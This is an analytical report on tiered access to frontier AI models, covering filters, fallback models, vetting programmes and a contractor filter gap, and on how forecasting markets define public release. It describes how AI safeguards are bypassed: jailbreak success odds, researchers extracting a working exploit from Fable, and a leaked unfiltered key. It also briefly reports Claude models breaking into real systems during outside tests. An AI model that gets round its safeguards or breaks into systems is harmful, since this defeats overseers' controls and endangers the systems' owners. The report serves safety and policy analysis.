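Anthropic and OpenAI now offer some of a model's abilities only to customers they have vetted, and sell the rest to anyone who signs up. There is no single answer to whether such a model is public, because two customers can send it the same hacking question and get very different amounts of help.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, so Anthropic sells it to all users. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so price doesn't determine which version a user gets.

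There have been more than two levels of access, although Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, describes Mythos 5.2 as the version without those safeguards. When Anthropic launched version 5 in June 2026, it lifted safeguards field by field. Members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical software, got the model with its hacking safeguards off. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off but the hacking safeguards on. The table shows which model would answer each group's requests under that plan.

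| Group | Ordinary coding and writing | Hacking | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who signs up | Full model | Weaker model | Weaker model for most requests |
| Glasswing partners | Full model | Full model | Probably the weaker model |
| Selected biologists | Full model | Weaker model | Full model |

Safety classifiers check Fable's traffic for signs of misuse. If one detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. The same happens with suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

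The full model should therefore have counted as public in June under a threshold for AI that speeds up software development. For a threshold on hacking, the public mostly had access to Opus 4.8.

### Why the fallback matters

The quality of the fallback model can matter more than the accuracy of the filter. Suppose a filter catches a share *c* of dangerous requests. The strong model would succeed at a share *s* of them and the fallback model at a share *w*. The share of requests that get useful help is then:

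*c* × *w* + (1 − *c*) × *s*

If *c* is 99%, *s* is 80% and *w* is 30% (invented figures), the result is 30.5%. Improving the filter to 99.9% lowers this only to about 30%. Replacing the fallback with a newer model that succeeds 45% of the time raises it to about 45%, even though the strong model and its filter have not changed.

Anthropic has replaced the fallback model that receives blocked biology requests, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by August. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on version 5.1, paddo (2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. A fallback model can have its own safeguards, which would lower *w*, but a company that assesses only the strong model and its filter will miss much of what the public can do.

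The formula gives the average for single requests, but a persistent user could do better. If 1% of attempts got past the filter and each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer from the strong model. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

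The public's access can also change without a new model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones. On 7 August it introduced a retrained classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), reduced the number of biology requests redirected from Fable to Opus 5 by about 85% in testing. Fable could then help people interpret laboratory results or study for an exam. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

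Someone tracking releases would have recorded nothing that day, while someone tracking "biology capability" would have recorded a large increase in public access. Public access to help with weapons probably didn't change, provided that Anthropic drew its new boundary correctly. A threshold therefore has to define the capability narrowly enough to separate help with a blood test from help with a virus.

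Filters also make a model less useful to ordinary users. paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its safeguards against hacking interfered with unrelated tasks.

Known misuse has involved weaker models. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, which date from December 2025 to August 2026, involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. This fits the idea that abusers use whichever model is easiest to get. It is only weak evidence that Fable's safeguards work, because Fable was on sale for less than three of those nine months and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

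### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak Blue

OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Astra is the first model that the company has rated Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without human direction, given suitable tools and access. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days after publishing that assessment. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever "broadly deployed".

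OpenAI has made Astra, a Critical hacking model, public, but saying only that would be misleading, because the general public got it with refusal training, classifiers and monitoring that limit its help with hacking. At launch, OpenAI offered Astra for advanced security work only to a small group of testers, with members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, to follow.

OpenAI's published hacking scores for Astra describe the less restricted setting. According to a note with the results, they "reflect capabilities with Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs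 JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

That is the right setting for deciding whether the underlying model is dangerous, but the scores don't show what an ordinary subscriber can do. In Anthropic's launch chart for Fable 5, classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tests. But Anthropic had set Fable to block requests outright for those tests, instead of passing them to Opus 4.8 as it would for a paying customer. Opus 4.8's answers may have been useful. Someone comparing the two companies' charts could therefore overestimate the public's access to Astra's hacking skills and underestimate the hacking help available through Fable.

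OpenAI's refusal figures are closer to what the public experiences. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten jailbreaks would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's refusals. The real chance could be higher, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure, or lower, because OpenAI also runs classifiers on top of the model's own refusals and repeated attempts can draw attention to an account.

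OpenAI can also give two ordinary subscribers different levels of access. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests, and OpenAI's monitoring covers more of the account's history. A risk score lets OpenAI restrict a suspicious user without restricting everyone. But an attacker can open a new account with a clean history, so the score works well only if OpenAI can link the two accounts or the new one soon behaves suspiciously. Neither of OpenAI's posts explains how the company assesses accounts.

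### Who passes the vetting

Access to Mythos or Daybreak Blue depends on an organisation's purpose as well as its identity, which is a stronger check than the consumer services in the last section apply. *Path to Astra* says that Daybreak Blue supports defensive work but lists no other criteria for joining. The US government partly decided who could use Mythos 5. Before lifting its June export controls on both Claude models, it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

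These programmes can grow quickly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Project Glasswing expanded from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. If each let 50 employees use the model, 10,000 people would have access. Anthropic can judge whether a bank has a good reason to test its software, but the bank probably decides which staff get a login. A malicious employee, or a criminal who steals an employee's password, may then have the same access as the bank's security team.

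Some organisations use less restricted models without having joined such a programme. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that outside evaluators of models' hacking skills and some early-access partners work with reduced safeguards. Evaluators have good reason to, since they can't measure what a model could do for an attacker if a filter blocks every test. Anthropic asked these organisations to follow new rules on isolation and monitoring only after Claude models had broken into real systems during outside tests.

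### Fifty thousand contractors without biology filters

By far the largest known group with unfiltered access was contractors who had never applied for it. AI companies pay such contractors to converse with their models and rate the answers, and use the results in training. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biology classifiers hadn't run on any traffic from its platforms for this work between May 2025, when it first deployed models with those safeguards, and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

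The cause was a marker meant for Anthropic's internal traffic. It switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges or sending them for review. The transcripts themselves survived, so Anthropic could search them later. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just choose between prepared answers.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Anthropic concedes in the report that many of the vendors' checks wouldn't have kept out even "CB-1 threat actors", apparently individuals and small groups with limited resources who might seek a known chemical or biological weapon. It adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

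Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February during this period, listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections and rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk to "low", because it originally hadn't considered the contractor platforms.

Whether the fifty thousand contractors had *public* access depends on the test. Judged by the number of users, their access was close to public. Many products that anyone can buy have fewer users, and fifty thousand is five times the lowest figure that NTIA suggested in 2024 as a possible meaning of "widely available", though NTIA was asking about organisations and published weights.

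Judged by vetting, the contractors' access was not public, because they had to be hired first. But a job application is a weak barrier to someone planning an attack for months, especially when the job is paid. The American state laws would probably not treat the contractors' access as deployment either, because they exempt sharing a model with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it.

Judged by monitoring, the contractors had more access to dangerous biology than the public did. The classifiers applied to customers who paid for the same model but not to contractors. Anthropic could also review customers' suspicious requests at the time, while no one was looking at the contractors' requests.

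The simple model of added misuse helps reconcile these answers. Close to 100% of the contractors had access to the unfiltered capability, but probably very few of them were would-be attackers. People took the job for the money, and the gap wasn't public knowledge, so an outsider looking for an unfiltered model wouldn't have known to apply. This wasn't public access, then, but it wasn't trusted access either, because nobody had established that the contractors could be trusted with the capability. A risk assessment should have counted them as a separate group of 50,000 people with full access.

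To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which Anthropic's own teams had produced. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which workers are paid to try to draw harmful answers from a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found a few conversations that might have served good or bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

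The search was weakest among the red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker would most likely have hidden. Staff read only 30 of the 378, chosen at random, so if one had come from someone with a real interest in a weapon, there was about an 8% chance that they read it. According to Anthropic, red-teaming is the kind of job through which an attacker could have gained access, and dangerous requests would have looked like ordinary work there.

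### Published weights and what training leaves out

A developer that publishes its weights can't offer one level of access to the public and another to vetted defenders, because anyone can download the model and run it without filters. The most lasting way for the developer to limit what such a model will do is to leave material out of its training.

Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data of a new open-weight model. The developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test. The new one scores 80%, but would have scored 90% with the material. Removing the material reduced the improvement by a sixth, and anyone who can run the model or rent it from a host can still use the remaining capability.

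Removing a model's hacking ability could achieve little if much of that ability comes from general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Removal may work better for abilities that depend on rare facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen.

Leaving material out of the training data is still harder to undo than filters or refusal training. To restore a missing skill, users have to find suitable material and train the model on it, which probably takes more data and expertise. But everyone loses the skill equally, so a hospital's security team that downloads the model gets the same weakened hacking ability as a criminal. Anthropic can instead give the security team Mythos and the criminal Fable, as long as it can tell the two users apart.

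### Access to a capability, for a class of users

These cases all suggest defining access separately for each capability and each class of users. A class has access to a capability if its members can in practice get it from the model as the company serves it to them. This includes help from a fallback model and anything they could get past the safeguards with the effort expected of them. The capability is public if anyone can join that class.

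By this definition, Fable 5.2's ordinary programming skill is public, but the advanced hacking skill in the same weights is not, as long as the filters work. Any hacking skill left in a model with published weights is also public, at least for people who can afford to run or rent the model. If OpenAI admitted every applicant to Daybreak Blue, Astra's advanced hacking skill would become public that day, without a new release or any change to the weights.

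As with voice cloning, the answer depends on who the threshold is about. Fable's filters may be enough to keep a capability from novices, but a well-funded team with months to work is more likely to find a way around them, or to get someone hired at a partner organisation.

Fable's history shows why a single access label for a whole model works badly. Classing Fable as public at full strength would have overstated the public's access to its hacking abilities by ignoring the safeguards. If it had been classed as restricted because Anthropic vets Mythos users, the label would have been misleading too, since anyone could use the model's full strength in more than 95% of sessions.

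### When outsiders can't check the safeguards

This definition gives companies credit for safeguards, which is risky when outsiders can't inspect them. A company that wants to release a dangerous model has a reason to exaggerate how well its filters work. Even an honest company can be wrong, as Anthropic was in February. A test based on published weights is much easier to apply, because anyone can check whether the weights are online.

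Outsiders can still test the public version. Soon after Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, provide a working attack. Their report prompted the June export controls. Anthropic responded with a classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. According to paddo, when users complained in July that Fable had become worse, an outside testing firm took only a day to show that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

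Government testers have also been useful. Before Fable 5's launch, more than 1,000 hours of attempts in a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the institute is much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new hacking classifier and called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", though the public learned of that verdict from Anthropic.

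None of this testing could have revealed the contractor gap, because a tester with a customer's account would have encountered working filters and had no way of knowing that 50,000 other people had none. Anthropic missed the gap for eleven months, and finding it made the company think similar problems were more likely. thezvi also concludes that someone who claims to have defeated the classifiers may well have gone around them instead.

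The objection is largely right about groups that outsiders don't know exist, but simpler definitions have the same problem. Calling a model's weights unpublished assumes that nobody has stolen and shared them. In spring 2026, a few contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had officially given only to selected defenders, and could use it for about two weeks without filters that blocked biology requests. A test based only on the official release would have missed this access too.

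A better response is to put the burden of proof on the company. It would have to list every group that uses a model, with each group's size and safeguards and who vets and monitors its members. A safeguard would count only if an outside body had tested it in the setting the group uses. Otherwise, an assessor would assume that the group has access to the model's full capability. Under this rule, the February assessment would have had to include 50,000 people with unfiltered access unless Anthropic showed that the filters worked on their traffic. Anthropic would have discovered that the filters didn't work when it tried to show this.

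A company could still leave a group off the list, by mistake or on purpose, so the outside body would need to see the company's internal traffic as well as its public product. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the risk reports, but it didn't request one for the August report.

Any such test would also go out of date quickly. In Fable 5's first two months on sale, Anthropic replaced its hacking classifier, retrained its biology classifier and changed the model that answers blocked biology requests. A test run at launch would have covered none of these changes, so the outside body would have to repeat the relevant tests whenever the company changed a filter or fallback model.

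## Public availability in forecasting questions

Governments and companies can use forecasting questions to estimate when a dangerous capability will reach the public. A law or company policy can leave "publicly available" vague for years, but someone eventually has to settle a forecasting question, using written rules called resolution criteria. If these criteria describe something other than the danger people care about, even an accurate forecast can mislead them.

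On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if the answer is Yes, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. Metaculus collects forecasts without betting, and Manifold uses play money. Kalshi's staff decide how its questions are answered, while on Polymarket the holders of a digital token called UMA vote on unclear cases. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally decides.

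An imprecise word in a forecasting question can delay large payouts. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports on a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. The word "public" causes similar problems in questions about AI.

### What a release has to include

The loosest questions require only an announcement. Metaculus hosted both *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) and *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024). It settled both at the same hour on 7 August 2025, so the difference in wording didn't matter. It would have mattered for Voice Engine, which OpenAI announced in 2024 but held back from general release.

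Questions about general availability usually specify who must be able to sign up. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* required GPT-5 to be "available for anyone to access", free or by subscription, in 2023. The final crowd forecast was 2%, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* was more exact, requiring access in at least four of nine listed countries and not counting the release of a smaller version alone.

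Waitlists can also change the date a model counts as publicly available. Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* (2026) excludes products with a waitlist, but Polymarket's rules on Claude Mythos accept a waitlist that is open to all. If a company starts admitting people from an open waitlist on 1 June and drops the list on 1 August, the two rules give dates two months apart.

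Few of these questions set an exact price cap. The Manifold question on GPT-5 accepted a product open to "any consumer willing to pay". Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called* required the model to be free or available at "a reasonable cost", with a ChatGPT Plus membership as the example. A $200-a-month plan would satisfy the first rule, but traders could dispute whether it satisfies the second.

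Other questions require published weights. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* excludes models available only through an API. In another question on open-source AI, the author had to clarify whether models with proprietary but widely available licences, such as Llama, would count. According to a summary on Manifold, they probably would, because the author chose a broad, "non-legalistic" reading. As with export controls, a broad reading reflects the risk of misuse better than a strict one.

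### One model, opposite answers

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how much wording can matter, because several questions had different rules for the same events. A leak on 26 March revealed Claude Mythos, which Anthropic confirmed was in early-access testing. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. It released version 5.1 of both models on the same terms on 1 September.

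Hari's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026) compares two Kalshi questions on these releases. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026) records the rules and result of a Polymarket question, and Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026) also covers the June launch.

| Question | Which model counted | Who needed access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, public release of Mythos | One called Mythos | The public, though an expensive subscription was enough | No at all four deadlines from 15 June to 1 September |
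| Polymarket, Mythos by 9 June | One called Mythos, one that Anthropic described as "Mythos-class", or the leaked model | The public, though an open waitlist was enough | Yes |
| Manifold, Fable by 17 June | One called Claude Fable | The public, developers using an API, or customers of a major cloud catalogue | Yes |
| Kalshi, next Mythos-class model | One branded Mythos or Fable, except Fable 5 | The public, as in Kalshi's other question | Yes on 1 September |

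Kalshi and Polymarket both required public access but gave opposite answers because of the model's name. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model, which was enough for Polymarket. Under the earlier rules in Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026), which had no clause covering this, Fable 5 would have counted only if Anthropic or credible news reports had confirmed that it was the leaked model. The answer could therefore have depended on how Anthropic described the model, even though public access would have been the same.

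Kalshi's two questions had different answers on 1 September because Fable 5.1, the version the public could buy, counted for only one of them. Hari attributes the difference to the clause about who may use the model, but that clause was the same in both questions.

The name also strongly affected the forecasts. According to ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026), Kalshi's prices on 3 June implied an 80% chance of a public Mythos release before 1 September and an 89% chance before 1 January 2027. By the evening of 1 September, the first deadline had passed without a release, and buyers were offering 15 cents for the January contract while sellers were asking 24. Part of the drop came from the shorter time left, but Anthropic had meanwhile put a Mythos-class model on general sale twice.

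Hari puts the chance of another Mythos-tier release before January at 85%, and the chance that the public version would carry the Mythos name at 25%. Multiplying these gives 21%. Anyone who took the 21% as a forecast of public access to the underlying model would have been badly misled, although Kalshi's rule was clear and its staff applied it correctly.

Polymarket's Yes would also have been a poor guide to a hacking threshold, because Fable 5 passed hacking requests to a weaker model. None of the four questions in the table has a rule about what a model refuses to do.

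The June export controls also meant that traders had to agree on what would count as restored access after Anthropic switched both models off on 12 June. Polymarket's question on Mythos 5 (2026) required only that one American partner regain access. Another Polymarket question, listed by Orrery (2026), required public access within the United States and had a clause about restrictions by nationality. In Manifold's *Will Claude Fable 5 be a accessible in a Claude max 20x*, which concerned one subscription plan, a trader asked what would happen if access returned only for Americans or required identity checks. The question's one-line rule covered neither case.

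### Dates for public and unreleased models

Trackers of AI progress also have to choose a date for each model. METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete uses release dates, which are clear for a generally available model but ambiguous for one that only selected partners can use.

If the milestone is an AI at least as capable as the leaked Mythos model, a tracker that includes unreleased models would date it to 26 March 2026 or earlier. A tracker that requires general availability would date it to 9 June, at least 75 days later, provided that Fable 5 was at least as capable as the leaked model.

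The early October date for published weights is an estimate, made by adding four months to 9 June. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that open models have lagged the best closed ones by roughly four months on average since January 2026, or about 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The measured lag depends on which closed models count. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* measures the time between the release of the first closed model with a given level of ability and the release of a downloadable model that matches it. If a downloadable match for Mythos had appeared on 9 October, the lag would have been four months from Fable 5's launch, but about six and a half months from the leak. A forecaster who estimates the lag from public releases and adds it to the date of a private release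 will expect the downloadable model too early.

Not every forecasting question should depend on public access. Under the rules of a Polymarket question about a model's leaderboard score, previous public access was "irrelevant". That is reasonable for measuring what AI can do, and unreleased models also matter if the danger comes from a company's own staff or from theft. A forecast about misuse by the public needs to use the later date, when the public gets access to the model.

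### The Forecasting Research Institute's biology study

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports how 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters expected particular AI capabilities to change biological risk. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first with no conditions and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

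| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards would keep the weights of frontier models closed and make the models harder to jailbreak. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. Together these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of restricting access to AI, because DNA screening could also stop an attacker who already has an unfiltered model but still needs the material.

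The two AI conditions involve very different kinds of access. An unreleased model could reach the required score on the virology test without any member of the public using it. Under the influenza condition, non-experts have used AI successfully, which is much closer to the access that matters for misuse. But a study's result can still overstate what people could do outside it, as with the laboratory trial.

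Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. Even so, a second survey suggests that later estimates of the risk didn't rise towards 1.5%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site laboratory trial. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents and the second also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. One possible explanation is that the experts in the first survey had treated a high test score as a sign that attackers would soon have much more practical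 help.

In the second survey, 65 people answered again after learning that AI hadn't significantly helped novices complete the laboratory trial's core tasks. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and the rest left it unchanged. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The virologists had overestimated the novices most, predicting that 40% of those with AI would succeed, when only 5.2% did.

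Parry and colleagues then described a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk was then 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success only roughly doubled the estimated risk. This makes sense if attackers face obstacles that the trial removed, such as getting materials and a laboratory. If half the novices succeeded, the median rose to 1.3%, close to the first survey's estimate if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. But forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in an actual repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

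### Drafting a question on voice cloning

Suppose someone asks, "Will a convincing live voice clone be publicly available before 1 July 2027?" "Convincing" here means that the clone can hold a phone conversation and fool the speaker's family. The table applies three definitions of "publicly available" to an invented timeline.

| Date | Event | Definition met | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2027 | A company demonstrates the tool and gives it to 20 film studios | Announcement | Yes |
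| 3 May 2027 | Anyone in the US can subscribe for $500 a month, but the speaker must read a consent phrase | General availability | Yes |
| 20 September 2027 | A university publishes the weights of an equally good model, which takes a programmer two days to set up | Published weights | No |
| 14 January 2028 | A website offers the university's model for $5, with only a ticked box to confirm consent | None of the three for the first time | |

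Starting in September, a fraud gang with a programmer could clone a stranger's voice. A beginner acting alone would probably have to wait until January, more than eight months after general availability, and none of the three definitions gives January as the date.

A version about casual misuse could fix the missing details as follows:

| Detail | Rule |
|---|---|
| User | 20 adults who have never edited audio or written code |
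| Speaker | A stranger who has agreed to the test but gives the user no help beyond a 30-second public video |
| Budget | $50, including failed attempts, for someone with a phone and an ordinary laptop |
| Time | Eight hours, including setup and learning |
| Checks | Users may try any service, but may not use false identity documents or ask the speaker to read a phrase |
| Quality | At least five of ten friends or relatives believe a two-minute call is from the speaker |
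| Judges | Three named audio researchers, who run the test in the last two weeks of June 2027 |
| Answer | Yes if at least 10 of the 20 users succeed, No if fewer do, and annulled if nobody runs the test |

Annulling a question means that nobody's forecast on it counts. Without annulment, a lack of funding for the test could be mistaken for evidence that beginners can't clone voices. Metaculus settled *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) as No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, then annulled the 2026 part. Annulment avoids a false answer but wastes the forecasters' work.

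The detailed version is expensive to settle. At $25 an hour for the user, $50 for tools and $5 for each of the ten listeners, one user costs $300, so testing 20 users costs $6,000 before paying the judges. Twenty users are also too few to settle a close case reliably. If only 40% of all such beginners could succeed, the correct answer would be No, but at least 10 of the 20 would still succeed 24% of the time. Testing 100 users with the same 50% pass mark would cut the chance of a wrong Yes to about 3% but raise the cost to $30,000. Each test also covers only one date, so finding the month in which the capability became public would take repeated tests.

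A rule that is easier to check could require a service that lets anyone in the United States clone a voice for $50 or less without the speaker's help. One person could check most of this in an afternoon by reading price lists and terms of use, though the rule would also need separate evidence of quality. On the invented timeline, it gives the same date as the detailed test, 14 January 2028. The rule could give the wrong answer if beginners could easily bypass a service's consent check, because the terms describe the check but not how well it works.

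Another easy approach is to ask several simple questions and compare the answers. Metaculus asks when a model trained with far more computing power than GPT-4 will be released. In a separate question, *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude*, it asks when such a model will be "downloadable by the general public". For 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power, lbiii's page listed median dates of May 2029 for release and December 2031 for download. That gap of two and a half years is useful information that a single question would not provide.

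But each extra question divides the forecasters' attention. For a model with a million times GPT-4's computing power, the same page listed a median forecast of June 2032 for release and April 2032 for download, although a model can't be downloadable before its release. Only 21 people had answered the release question, and only 11 had answered the download question.

Question writers can also save effort by leaving room for judgement. The Manifold question on GPT-5's "reasonable cost" let its author update the criteria to match the spirit of the question. This can fix a badly worded question, but traders then have to predict the author's opinion as well as the event. That is reasonable for a play-money market, but a government that will spend millions on fraud prevention if the answer is Yes has good reason to pay $30,000 for a proper test.
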